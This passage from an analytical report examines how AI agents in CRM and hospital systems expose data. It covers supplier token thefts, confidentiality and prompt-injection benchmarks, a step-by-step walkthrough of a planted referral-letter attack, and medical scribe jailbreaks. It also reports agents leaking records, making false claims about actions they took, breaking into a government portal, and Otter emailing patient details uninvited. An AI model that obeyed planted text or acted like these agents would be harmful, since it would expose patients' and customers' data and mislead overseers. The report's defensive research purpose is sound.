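Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales staff's notes, but no passwords or payment card data. The head of one of its partner firms told Millward that this looked like "a whole bunch of normal CRM data". That description fits what Huntress lost, but FINRA's list of stolen data also includes support cases, the kind of record that the Drift thief searched for passwords.

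### Serviceaide and Catholic Health

A supplier may also hold a copy of the records, in which case an outsider doesn't need a key. Serviceaide, a Californian company that sells AI agents and IT support software, kept a searchable database for Catholic Health, a non-profit hospital system in Buffalo, New York. The HIPAA Journal reports that from September 19 to November 5, 2024, anyone who found the database on the internet could read it without logging in.

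Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), a letter to patients, says the database may have held their names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth, medical and insurance information, prescriptions, and email addresses or usernames with passwords. The exposure is confirmed, but the company found no evidence that anyone had copied the data and could not rule it out. Serviceaide learned of the problem on November 15, 2024, and dated its letter May 9, 2025. It attributed most of the delay to working out whose data was involved.

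The letter does not give the total number of patients. The HIPAA Journal and Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients* both report 483,126, and the Becker's article adds that Serviceaide reported the breach to the US health department on May 9.

Nothing in the Becker's article or in Serviceaide's letter supports the headline's suggestion that an agent leaked the records. The letter describes the company's work for Catholic Health as IT support management and doesn't mention AI. Somebody left a database open, which has happened at companies of every kind.

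### A campaign that needed no agent

These breaches happened in largely the same way as ordinary supplier breaches, even though the products were described as using AI. The Drift and Klue intruders both started from GitHub, then took keys that a connector without AI would also have needed. Cory Michal, the security chief of AppOmni, told CyberScoop that abuse of OAuth tokens had long been a blind spot in most companies. Thieves have also obtained such keys without breaching a supplier. Microsoft found that in a campaign that began in mid-2025, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve a malicious application disguised as a Salesforce data tool.

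A campaign reported in August 2026 shows how much an attacker can reach without a stolen key. Companies use Salesforce and ServiceNow, a platform for handling IT and service requests, to build portals where the public can look up information. Requests from visitors who haven't logged in run under a built-in "guest user", which has its own permissions. If an administrator lets the guest user read customer records, anyone on the internet can read them.

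In *The "City-Forum" Campaign*, Bachrach (2026) traced automated requests to such portals back to a single server. The targets included telecoms companies, banks, software vendors and public bodies. The busiest target logged more than 560,000 events from that server, but these were requests, not stolen records. Bachrach works for Reco, which sells a product that checks for these misconfigurations, but Salesforce had itself warned of a similar campaign in March, in *Protecting Your Data* (2026).

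Bachrach found that the attacker had held the server since at least March 2025, but could not say when the scanning began. The Hacker News' *One Attacker Has Scraped Both Salesforce and ServiceNow Portals Since 2025* (2026) nonetheless treats the attacker as having scraped portals for that whole period.

| Case | What gave outsiders access | Known role of AI | Did data leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 2025 | Tokens stolen from the supplier | The chatbot was the reason customers had issued the tokens | Yes |
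| Klue, 2026 | Tokens stolen from the supplier | None beyond the supplier's AI product | Yes |
| Serviceaide, 2024 | A database open without a login | None | Unknown |
| Portal scraping, reported 2026 | Guest users with too much access | None | Yes, according to Reco |

In both the portal scraping and the token thefts, an identity belonging to no particular person could read more than its job required. But an administrator who misconfigures a portal exposes one organisation's data, whereas the break-in at Salesloft put hundreds of organisations at risk, however carefully each had set up its own system.

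### What an agent adds

Agents could make this kind of breach worse in three ways, though the evidence is uneven.

Agents tend to need wider permissions than older applications. A chatbot that creates leads has little obvious use for the full list of a company's Salesforce users, yet the thief could query that list with Drift's tokens. Klue's tokens gave access to a similar range of records, including contracts and support cases, so excessive access is not limited to chatbots. But an agent chooses what to look up, so an administrator can't easily predict which records it will need and has a reason to approve access to more. No one has published a comparison of the permissions that companies grant to agents and to older applications.

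Agents also connect to more services, because an assistant that can see email, chat and files as well as the CRM is more useful. The Drift case gives this some support. According to Krebs on Security, the stolen tokens included keys to Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and OpenAI. The thief used some of them to read email. Klue was again similar, with tokens for nine outside products.

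The third concern is that theft can look like normal automated traffic. Supplier software queries a CRM system all day under an approved identity, so a thief using the same token doesn't trigger the usual alerts for strange logins. Microsoft writes that the activity in the 2025 thefts through Drift and through Gainsight, another Salesforce supplier, often "appeared indistinguishable from legitimate integration behavior".

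That is only partly true, because Salesforce did notice both the Drift and the Klue thefts. Datadog Security Labs found that the Klue thieves requested so much at once that many requests failed, which would be unusual for an established application. Such clues depend on the real software being predictable. An agent writes new queries for each task and may well get some wrong, so a burst of broad or failed requests would be weaker evidence of a thief.

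Customers can also check where a request comes from, not just what it asks for. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of internet addresses, and that they should treat a Drift token used from anywhere else as suspect. The same test would work for an agent if its supplier runs it from fixed addresses and the thief is not sending queries from inside the supplier's own systems.

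## How well do agents protect customer data in controlled tests?

Agents still leak customer data in controlled tests, though less often than in 2025. That year, they almost never refused a customer's request for confidential data unless instructed to, and text planted in bank records made them send out personal details in roughly 15% to 20% of attempts. Newer models follow confidentiality instructions more closely and act on planted text less often, but every model in two large 2026 tests failed at least some of the time.

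### CRMArena-Pro

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce's AI research group, tests how agents handle ordinary CRM work. The researchers filled two Salesforce test organisations with invented records, 29,101 for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers. The agent could search these records but not change them. The test covered 19 kinds of task, such as routing a support case to the right employee or checking a quote against pricing policy.

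The benchmark also contains 480 requests the agent should refuse. Some are for another customer's details, such as a phone number or an order. Others are for internal figures, such as how long staff take to handle a case, or for confidential company knowledge, such as the rules for judging a sales lead.

Another language model, GPT-4o, reads what the agent did and gives a pass only if the agent clearly declined for reasons of privacy or confidentiality. An agent that searches, finds nothing and says so fails, as does one that discloses a stranger's phone number. The score is therefore a refusal rate, and not every failure was a leak. The tested models got most ordinary customer questions wrong, so many of their answers to forbidden questions were probably wrong too.

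With standard instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of the requests for confidential information. The researchers then added a rule that named all three kinds of request and told the agent to decline them. The table shows results for seven of the models when the customer sent a single message to the company that sells to businesses.

| Model | Refusals, standard instructions | Refusals, with the rule | Task score, standard instructions | Task score, with the rule |
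|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.4% | 11.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Even the best model refused fewer than two-thirds of the requests that its instructions explicitly prohibited. These instructions worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell to 47.9%.

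Huang and colleagues conclude that protecting confidentiality reduces task performance, but their results support this only weakly. In the single-message test, only two of the nine models lost more than one point. In longer conversations, seven of the nine scored lower, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 26.1% to 15.1%, but Llama 4 Maverick rose from 22.0% to 28.1%. Each score is based on 200 questions, so a change of a few points could be due to chance.

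### Data theft in a simulated bank

In CRMArena-Pro, people asked the agents openly for data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested data theft through planted text instead. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools and everyday tasks and hides an attacker's text in the data those tools return. AgentDojo's banking section has 16 tasks, such as making a payment or summarising a statement. The agent handles bank accounts rather than CRM records, but it is in the same position as a CRM agent because it reads personal data and an outsider's text and can send email.

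AgentDojo's existing attacks could steal data only from a source the attacker controlled. The new attacks targeted any data the agent had read while doing its task. The planted text was written as an important message from the account holder, with instructions to email personal details to an outside address. Its four versions targeted ordinary details such as the balance and address, the password alone, or the password with one or two other details. An attack counted as successful if any sensitive detail leaked.

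The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the six models and about 40% of the time against Llama 4 (17B). Success depended heavily on what data the attack text requested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked ordinary details in 93% of runs, but when the text requested only a password, only Llama 4 ever leaked it. When the text requested the password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 3 of 16 tasks and Llama 4 in 2, while the other models never did, even when they sent other data. More models leaked the password when the text requested it along with two other details.

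Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training explains this caution about passwords. If so, the training taught models that passwords are sensitive, but not to be suspicious of requests to email a customer's details to a stranger. This is a problem for CRM systems, which mostly hold the kind of ordinary personal and business data that the models gave away.

The researchers then wrote 32 more banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time, and more often in tasks that involved looking up account information than in payments. Attack text that correctly named both the model and the account holder succeeded 16.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for text that named neither.

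Defences looked better on the original 16 tasks than on the full set of 48. On the original 16, two defences stopped every attack on GPT-4o: a detector that halted the agent when it detected an injection, and a method that repeated the user's request after each tool call. When the agent was limited to the tools its task required, 3.1% of attacks succeeded. On all 48 tasks, no defence stopped every attack. The detector and the tool limit kept the attack success rate close to zero, but repeating the request was much less effective than before. The detector also stopped the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks.

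### Which way the rates have moved

Both studies tested models that are now old. The 2026 studies use different tasks and attacks, so comparing them with the earlier results shows the direction of change better than its size.

Models have become much better at following a confidentiality rule. *Trilemma* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, in a simulation and varied only the confidentiality sentence in their instructions. Agents disclosed personal information in 71% of cases without such a sentence, 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strict one. In CRMArena-Pro, the open-weight models had refused fewer than 12% of the requests that the rule covered. But the 71% suggests that companies still can't rely on a model's own judgment if they forget to write the rule.

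*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of current models. It gave 19 models 41 tasks in simulated companies that used products such as Salesforce, HubSpot and Slack. Software recorded and blocked every message or change the agents attempted, and a person reviewed each run that the grading code flagged. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, most often a false claim about an action or a record. In 249 runs (11%), the agent tried to give sensitive data to the wrong audience, for example by telling a customer that customer's confidential risk score. Eighteen of the 19 models did this at least once. Planted text misled agents in 266 runs, and every model was misled at least once.

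These rates don't describe ordinary work, because nearly every task contained something that could lead the agent to commit a violation. The models' ranking also varied by type of task. In the 36 runs per model that involved confidential fields or planted documents, Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 3, GPT-6 Astra in 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33. On refunds and order support, Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18 runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

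An agent that refused everything would get a perfect confidentiality score on CRMArena-Pro. Sadon and colleagues therefore included some requests that only looked improper, and counted refusing them as a violation. Models wrongly refused these requests in only 7 runs. Some models still avoided violations by completing few tasks. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, at 23%, but did its task correctly in only 30 of 122 runs.

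Salesforce's newer benchmark, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), also measures rule-following separately from task completion. It tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in which agents change records as well as read them. In 165 of the tasks, certain actions, certain records or other people's identifiers were off limits. The systems respected all these limits in 91.2% of trials, but both respected them and completed the task correctly in only 66.8%. The 8.8% of trials with violations include every kind of forbidden action, so the share that would have exposed someone's data is smaller.

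Agents also seem to have become better at resisting planted text. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defence. A filter called PIGuard cut this to zero, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to their target brought the success rate back up to 8.2% overall and 13.2% on the banking tasks.

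A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can be misleading in other ways. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions, partly because the model often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The route of the attack can matter even more. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same planted text by two routes. Gemini 3 Flash followed it 8.8% of the time when it arrived in a tool's output, as a planted CRM record would, and 74.6% of the time when it was in the tool's description. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, following it 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description. Testing only tool outputs understated the risk only slightly for most models, but a company can't know in advance whether its model is an exception.

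### From one attempt to many

An attacker can plant text in many records, so a leak can be likely even if each attempt has a low chance of success. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 15% rate for GPT-4o, the chance of at least one leak from ten planted records is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

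*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more recent rates from a public contest in which 464 participants attempted about 271,000 attacks on 13 models. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least resistant.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one leak in 10 records | At least one leak in 100 records |
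|---|---|---|
| 15% (GPT-4o, banking study) | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (weakest model in the contest) | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% (strongest model in the contest) | 5% | 39% |

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a planted text that fails on a model once will probably fail again in a similar record. Suppose GPT-4o's 15% arose because 15% of task types always leak and the rest never do. An attacker whose 100 records all led to the same type of task would then have a 15% chance of getting data from all 100 and an 85% chance of getting nothing. The expected number of leaks would still be 15, the same as if the attempts were independent.

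Results on ordinary tasks show this kind of clustering. In Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on an average of 85.5% of tasks over three rounds and passed 78% of the tasks all three times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have passed only about 63% all three times.

Dependence can also help the attacker. Someone who learns that one wording failed can try another, and a wording that works in one company's system may work in many. In the contest, attacks that beat the most robust models also succeeded against other models 44% to 81% of the time. But an employee who notices one planted record can search for the rest. The formula shows why a rate of 0.5% isn't negligible, but it can't predict how likely a particular company is to lose data.

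### The bank balances that may not have been real

On December 3, 2026, Salesforce researchers Joseph, Venkit and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* that Muse, Meta's consumer AI agent, "delivered strangers' bank balances in the middle of a chat about fishing" while under test, which sounds like a serious leak.

The original Reuters report, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), is less certain. It describes an internal post from November by a Meta employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tides. Muse had added, unprompted, that the employee had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the figures belonged to someone else. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. A Meta spokesperson said that many of the messages employees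 had flagged as possible account mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up.

In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), a member of Meta's AI team says that Muse had built-in prompts to engage users between sessions, and that the messages it invented in response tended towards uncomfortable subjects such as money. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company with the most to lose from a real leak, and nobody outside Meta has confirmed it. Salesforce therefore presents as fact something the original report left open.

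Nothing in the Reuters account suggests that Muse had contacted a bank's agent, so the case also doesn't support Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that companies need to guard conversations between customers' agents and their own. The post introduces A2X Guard, a Salesforce product that checks such conversations. In the company's own test, it caught 75% of policy violations and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages.

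### What simulations leave out

Most of these tests leave out the access controls that a real CRM system would apply first. In CRMArena-Pro, an agent talking to one customer could look up other customers' phone numbers, so the numbers stayed private only if the model refused to share them. In a well-configured system, the agent's login wouldn't return those records, so the model couldn't expose them even if it failed to refuse. A badly configured system might give the agent access to far more data than any benchmark contains. The tests measure how a model behaves once it has access, but companies differ most in how much access they give.

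Simulated permissions are also simpler than real ones. Reuters, working with staff at the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, found that Muse could read encrypted messages on an Android phone through its permission to see notifications. A benchmark with a fixed list of tools would probably not reveal that kind of workaround.

Most of the tests also lack determined attackers. Alizadeh and colleagues used simple, well-known attack wordings and acknowledge that attackers with specialist knowledge might find weaknesses their study missed. The contest did have motivated attackers, but they could see the agent's full conversation, an advantage most outsiders lack. Simulations also usually include a way to send data out, such as an email tool. The researchers who attacked Agentforce mostly had to find their own, in flaws that a test of the model alone would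 not include.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much data gets out. The banking study counted one leaked address as a success, and a theft of the whole customer list would have counted the same. These tests can't measure how often anyone will attempt an attack, because the researchers plant the text themselves.

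## How easily can an agent with access to patient records be misdirected?

In simulations, planted text misdirects these agents fairly easily, especially into stating a false diagnosis. Getting them to disclose patient records is harder, and careful design can make it much harder still. Far less is known about the agents hospitals buy. Security researchers have published attacks on AI products that write clinical notes, but apparently no confirmed attack on an agent made by a major EHR vendor.

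### Where outside text enters a chart

People outside a hospital write much of what ends up in its charts. Patients fill in intake forms and send portal messages. Other clinics send referral letters, test reports and whole records, and staff scan whatever arrives on paper. *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), an account by the AI security company HiddenLayer of testing a commercial product, lists referral letters, imported PDFs and dental images with text in their metadata as places to plant instructions. Censinet, another vendor, adds portal messages and scanned PDFs.

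The clinician may not be able to see the planted text, because a model can receive a document's metadata and hidden layers along with the visible page. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, a study of models that read images as well as text, concludes that an attacker can hide instructions in virtually any data a medical AI system processes.

In the attacks on Salesforce, the text came in through one public form, so defenders knew where to look. Text can enter a patient's chart in many more ways, and once staff have filed a letter, it is stored with the hospital's own notes. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes how an instruction planted in a patient's notes could take effect later, when a different clinician asks for a summary. If the hospital sends the chart to another institution, the planted text goes with it.

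What a misdirected agent can do depends on its tools. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of how well agents do clinical work, gives them a typical set built on FHIR, the standard interface for health records. The agents can read lab results, medication orders and clinical notes, and create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. In a real hospital, an agent with these tools could meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, and referrals and patient messages could carry the data out.

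### One referral letter, from receipt to disclosure

*Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025), an article by a British GP, gives the example of an agent that processes a practice's incoming letters and then arranges tests and appointments. Suppose a clinic has a similar agent to file its correspondence and acknowledge referrals. An attack could go as follows.

1. A PDF arrives that appears to come from another practice and concerns a real patient of the clinic. Besides the usual clinical text, it contains a passage meant for the software.
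2. The agent opens the letter to find out whose chart it belongs in. The passage enters the model's input along with the clinic's own instructions.
3. The agent searches for the patient and opens the chart, as it must to file the letter. If the model follows the passage, it also fetches things that filing doesn't require, such as psychiatric notes or another patient's record.
4. The agent writes the usual acknowledgement, includes what it has fetched, and sends it to the contact address in the letter, which belongs to the attacker.
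5. The agent files the letter and closes the task. Staff see a filed referral and a sent reply.

Such a leak would be hard to spot because clinics routinely send clinical information to referring doctors. How much leaks depends on how the clinic set up the agent. If the agent can open only one chart per letter, the attacker gets at most one patient's data. If it takes addresses from a verified directory rather than from the letter, the reply goes to a real practice. Neither restriction would stop the letter from making the agent record something false, because the agent has to write in the chart to file the letter.

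### A report-writing system under attack

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested both kinds of harm on an application that writes medical reports, using invented patients. The original version copied the design of an existing application and gave a single agent every tool. The software built the model's input from data held on the user's side, where a logged-in user could change it. It also kept one running conversation for all users, so an instruction in one person's request could retrieve another patient's report.

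The redesigned version followed TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), a framework from the research firm Gartner. It divided the work among four agents. One chose the tools, one found the patient's data, one compared X-rays and one wrote the report. Each agent received only the data and tools it needed for its task and kept no memory between requests. The server now built the model's input, software blocked any tool call that wasn't on a fixed list, and a detector screened each request for injected text.

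Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes and ran each attack once on each of five small, cheap models, for 500 trials across the original design and the redesign. Text planted in the records of similar X-rays, which the agent looks up for comparison, succeeded 31% of the time against the original design and 10% against the redesign. For text planted in the clinical fields, the rate fell from 42% to 25%. Tampering with the request on its way to the server succeeded 59% of the time against the original design. Kearns didn't test it on the redesign, which no longer builds the model's input from anything a user can alter in transit.

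The attacker's goal made more difference than the route.

| Goal of the planted text | Trials per version | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnosis, through clinical fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| False diagnosis, through X-ray records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Disclosure of data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse of a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
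| Replacement of the report's content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The original disclosed patient records in seven trials and the redesign in none. The redesign's three disclosures revealed only technical details, such as the system's instructions or its list of tools. This is encouraging, but even if all 70 disclosure trials had sought patient records, a result of zero would be compatible with a true disclosure rate of about 4%.

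The redesign doesn't seem to have made the models much harder to fool. It stopped seven tool attacks that had worked on the original, but in six of them the model still tried to make the forbidden call and the software blocked it. Software can't block a false diagnosis in the same way, because the report-writing agent is supposed to state a diagnosis. Two planted texts disguised as physicians' notes worked on all five models in both versions. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the report's Covid-19 finding.

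The exact percentages deserve caution. The original application was easy to attack, and Kearns made all the changes at once, so it isn't clear which safeguards contributed most. The detector and the tool list together account for at most 12 of the 43 trials in which the redesign stopped a previously successful attack. Kearns also wrote the attacks, built the defences and scored the results alone, and sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the outcomes. Kearns did not adapt any attacks to the finished defences. Kearns works for AuraQ, a partner of the company whose platform the application runs on, although AuraQ had no role in the study.

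The attackers in this study also had more access than an outsider who can only send a referral letter. They could write in clinical fields or in the X-ray database, or they had a login. The referral letter is most like the clinical-field attacks, since Kearns assumes that text in those fields could come from another system as well as from a staff account.

Other medical experiments find that models readily accept false clinical instructions. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injections succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with commercial models, including 33 of 36 in which the advice could have done extreme harm. *MPIB* (2026) has 9,697 test cases and covers injection through retrieved documents as well as through the user's message. Across 13 models, a larger share of failures was moderately severe when the injection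 came through retrieved documents than when it came through the user's message. Both studies measured bad advice rather than leaked records. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) points out that *MPIB* and a similar benchmark test single models, so they can't show whether a team of agents would filter out planted text or spread it.

### Fetching identifiers the task doesn't need

Even without planted text, an agent can open data it doesn't need. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical questions about 100 invented patients, such as how to stage a patient's kidney disease. Two tools returned clinical data without identifiers, which was enough to answer the questions. A third returned names, Social Security numbers, addresses and other identifiers, and its description limited its use to tasks that required them. The identifiers were unique made-up values,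 so the researchers could check whether any appeared in an answer.

DeepSeek V4 Pro opened the identifiers unnecessarily in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%, excluding a condition that told the agents to gather everything. Claude Opus 4.8 never did, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 0.5% of trials without a privacy instruction and never with one. Opening the identifiers didn't clearly improve the answers.

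The wording of the request strongly affected how often models opened the identifiers. When the user simply asked the question, the three weaker models opened them about 1% of the time or less. When the user added, without evidence, that someone had already approved all tool calls, the rate rose to between 43% and 76%. The strictest privacy policy reduced unnecessary access to between 1.3% and 6.7% across all wordings. Under that policy, models that opened the identifiers left them out of the final answer in roughly half to nine-tenths of cases, which a hospital would miss if it checked only what its agents write.

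A privacy instruction can also make an agent too cautious. Given a moderate one, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups it needed, such as those to verify a patient's date of birth. A separate check before each lookup worked better in a follow-up test on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It cut the rate of hidden, unnecessary access from 3.7% to almost zero and blocked few necessary lookups. But the researchers gave the check the same rule they had used to label the tasks, so it would probably do worse on a ward, where it is less clear which lookups are necessary.

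Lee and colleagues used simulated tools rather than a live EHR system. The pressure on the model came from the user, not from a planted document, and no identifier reached an outsider. The results are still relevant to the third step of the referral example, in which the agent has to fetch more than filing requires, because some models do that after a single unsupported sentence.

### An analysis of the routes

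*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) maps the ways an attacker could use a hospital's AI assistant to interfere with care, leak records or block access to them. These include prompt injection, ordinary break-ins and tampering with the model. The paper analyzes a typical design and includes no measurements or attacks on a working system.

The method splits most routes into two stages: gaining a foothold, then using it. To score each step, the researchers find a known software flaw that resembles it and borrow that flaw's exploitability rating from CVSS, the severity scale. The rating, *E*, multiplies four factors: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user must do something. If an attacker has several options at one stage, the easiest sets the score. A complete route is only as easy as its harder stage:

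*E*(route) = min(*E*(foothold), *E*(use))

Prompt injection gets 3.89 for both stages, the highest possible value. The researchers add a fixed 3.60 for the harm done, which gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 after rounding. Thirteen of the 15 routes they score get 7.5, including all three that leak records. The researchers acknowledge that the scores cluster because of their assumptions, chiefly that most attackers can work over the internet without special access, and they say the scores are mainly for comparing defences. The scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

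Nagaraja and Bahsi conclude that many different attacks pass through a few shared weak points, such as logins and the software that passes tasks between the model and its tools. Using measures such as stronger logins and trusted devices to secure every foothold for prompt injection lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.3. Filters and a clearer separation of data from instructions lower it to 5.9 and may cost less.

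That ranking is a poor fit for the referral letter attack. The analysis assumes that the attacker must first hijack an account or a computer, steal a key, intercept traffic or already be an authorised user. An attacker who sends a letter can skip this stage because the clinic passes the letter to the agent. Stronger logins wouldn't help, so the cheaper filters matter more here than the scores indicate.

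### Tests of products on the market

The most serious published finding about a commercial health product concerns an AI scribe, software that drafts notes from doctor-patient conversations. In late 2025 a HiddenLayer researcher noticed a doctor using one during an appointment. Within two hours, HiddenLayer's team had found that text hidden in an imported document could take control of the scribe's model and use it to exploit a flaw in the service that produced PDFs.

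According to HiddenLayer, an attacker could have used that service to obtain the keys to the vendor's cloud systems, access to its connections with Epic and other record systems, and two weeks of transcripts. The scribe documented visits for more than two million patients a week. Such an attack would combine planted text with a supplier breach like the one that hit Drift's customers, because one document could expose every clinic the vendor served.

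HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks. It doesn't name the vendor or include a response from it, so outsiders can't check the account. HiddenLayer calls the case a breach in the title, but it describes what an attacker could have taken and reports no theft.

According to Green's *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, Mindgard, another security company, got the AI scribe Heidi to abandon its rules and offer diagnoses. About 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff in New Zealand's emergency departments use Heidi. Mindgard jailbroke Heidi by typing prompts into its own session, and did not attack anyone else's. Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, said the company had already found the problem and fixes for it, and called Mindgard's post "an overclaim". Both Heidi and Health New Zealand said the test exposed no patient data. SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable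 to prompt injection, security experts warn* reports that Mindgard also got Doctronic, an AI system that manages prescriptions, to reveal its instructions and accept changes to them. Neither test shows that an outsider could obtain patients' records.

### Why the evidence is thinner than for CRM systems

For CRM systems, researchers have published working attacks on named products, and Microsoft and Salesforce have confirmed and fixed the flaws. There appears to be no comparable published attack on an agent from a major EHR vendor. This could mean that EHR agents are safer, that fewer outsiders can test them, or that vendors and researchers disclose less.

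Safer design may explain some of it. Epic's assistant for clinicians drafts notes for review by a person, who might notice a false statement. But the draft wouldn't show which records the agent had opened, and nothing in the experiments suggests that medical agents resist planted text better than others do. Without a public test of the vendors' own agents, there is little basis for calling them safer.

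Limited access is a more convincing explanation. Zenity could build a copy of a customer service agent and connect it to a Salesforce test environment. Epic sells to health care organisations, so an independent researcher would probably need a hospital's cooperation to do the same. Researchers who study medical agents therefore tend to build substitutes. *PhysicianBench* runs on an open-source FHIR server, and Lee and colleagues wrote their own. Substitutes can't reveal a mistake in a vendor's code, like the one in Salesforce's Trusted URLs. There has also been less to test, since Epic's tool for building agents won't be generally available until 2027.

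Disclosure is probably a factor too. HiddenLayer withheld the name of the scribe it tested. Welsh argues that exaggerated findings make companies less willing to work openly with researchers, though a company that has just received bad publicity has an obvious reason to say so. Heidi Health (2026) has a policy inviting outsiders to report ways of reaching patient records without authorisation, and may pay them for it.

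In an August 2026 talk, Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin, said the company was using advanced AI models to search its several hundred million lines of code for security flaws, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More tidbits from Epic UGM*. The models could combine apparently unrelated faults into a new way to attack the system. Martin told hospitals to keep expecting a "higher-than-usual number of urgent security fixes", but the article doesn't say whether any of the flaws involved agents.

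This work could remove faults like the one in the scribe's PDF service, which let someone who misdirected the model reach the vendor's keys. It doesn't address the false diagnoses in Kearns's experiment, which didn't depend on a fault in the code. Epic may have other protections for its agents, but Martin's reported remarks were about the code.

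## What incidents have exposed health data through AI tools?

In 2024, an AI meeting assistant emailed details of seven patients to 65 current and former staff of an Ontario hospital. In 2026, an employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded data on 3,182 patients to an AI tool that the hospital had not approved. A few months earlier, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics but apparently did not reach anyone's personal records.

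Experiments on medical agents suggest that an agent could send patients' charts to an outsider after a hospital connects it to them. None of these incidents happened that way. The Ontario case comes closest, but the hospital never chose to use the tool.

### The meeting assistant in Ontario

Otter is a transcription service that runs in a web browser or as a phone app. If a user gives it access to a calendar, it can join the meetings listed there, transcribe them and email a summary to everyone invited. On September 23, 2024, it joined an online meeting where hospital physicians were discussing liver patients. The main record of the incident is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter addressed only to a "Health Information Custodian".

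The physician who owned the Otter account had left the hospital in June 2023. According to HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients*, he had used his personal email address for the meetings, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the recurring invitation, so the meetings stayed in his personal calendar. Otter found them there after he installed it on a personal device in September 2024. According to Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the AI agent attended without him.

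Otter emailed its summary, with a link to the full transcript, to all 65 people on the invitation. Both documents contained sensitive health information about the seven patients. Hannay (2025), in *AI bot recorded doctors' meeting, sent patient info*, reports that the recipients all worked or had worked at the hospital, and that some had no right to see the information. HR Reporter's headline wrongly says the email went to patients.

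Scassa presumes that one or more recipients alerted the hospital. That seems likely, since the email revealed that a recording existed. The hospital cancelled the former physician's invitation, among other steps, and reported the breach to the commissioner on December 17, twelve weeks after the meeting. The commissioner's letter followed in October 2025.

The law firm DWW attributes the incident to the personal email address and the invitation that nobody cancelled. Neither security gap involved AI, and without Otter they might have stayed harmless for years. The former employee could have ignored the old invitation and learned nothing from it, but Otter had access to his calendar and acted on the invitation, using a permission that everyone had forgotten.

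Otter also seems to have worked as designed. No attacker misdirected it, and the physician had agreed to let it use his calendar. The problem was that he had no authority to let it into the hospital's meetings, and the hospital hadn't given it permission. Tighter controls on the hospital's EHR system would not have helped, because Otter got the information from physicians' conversation.

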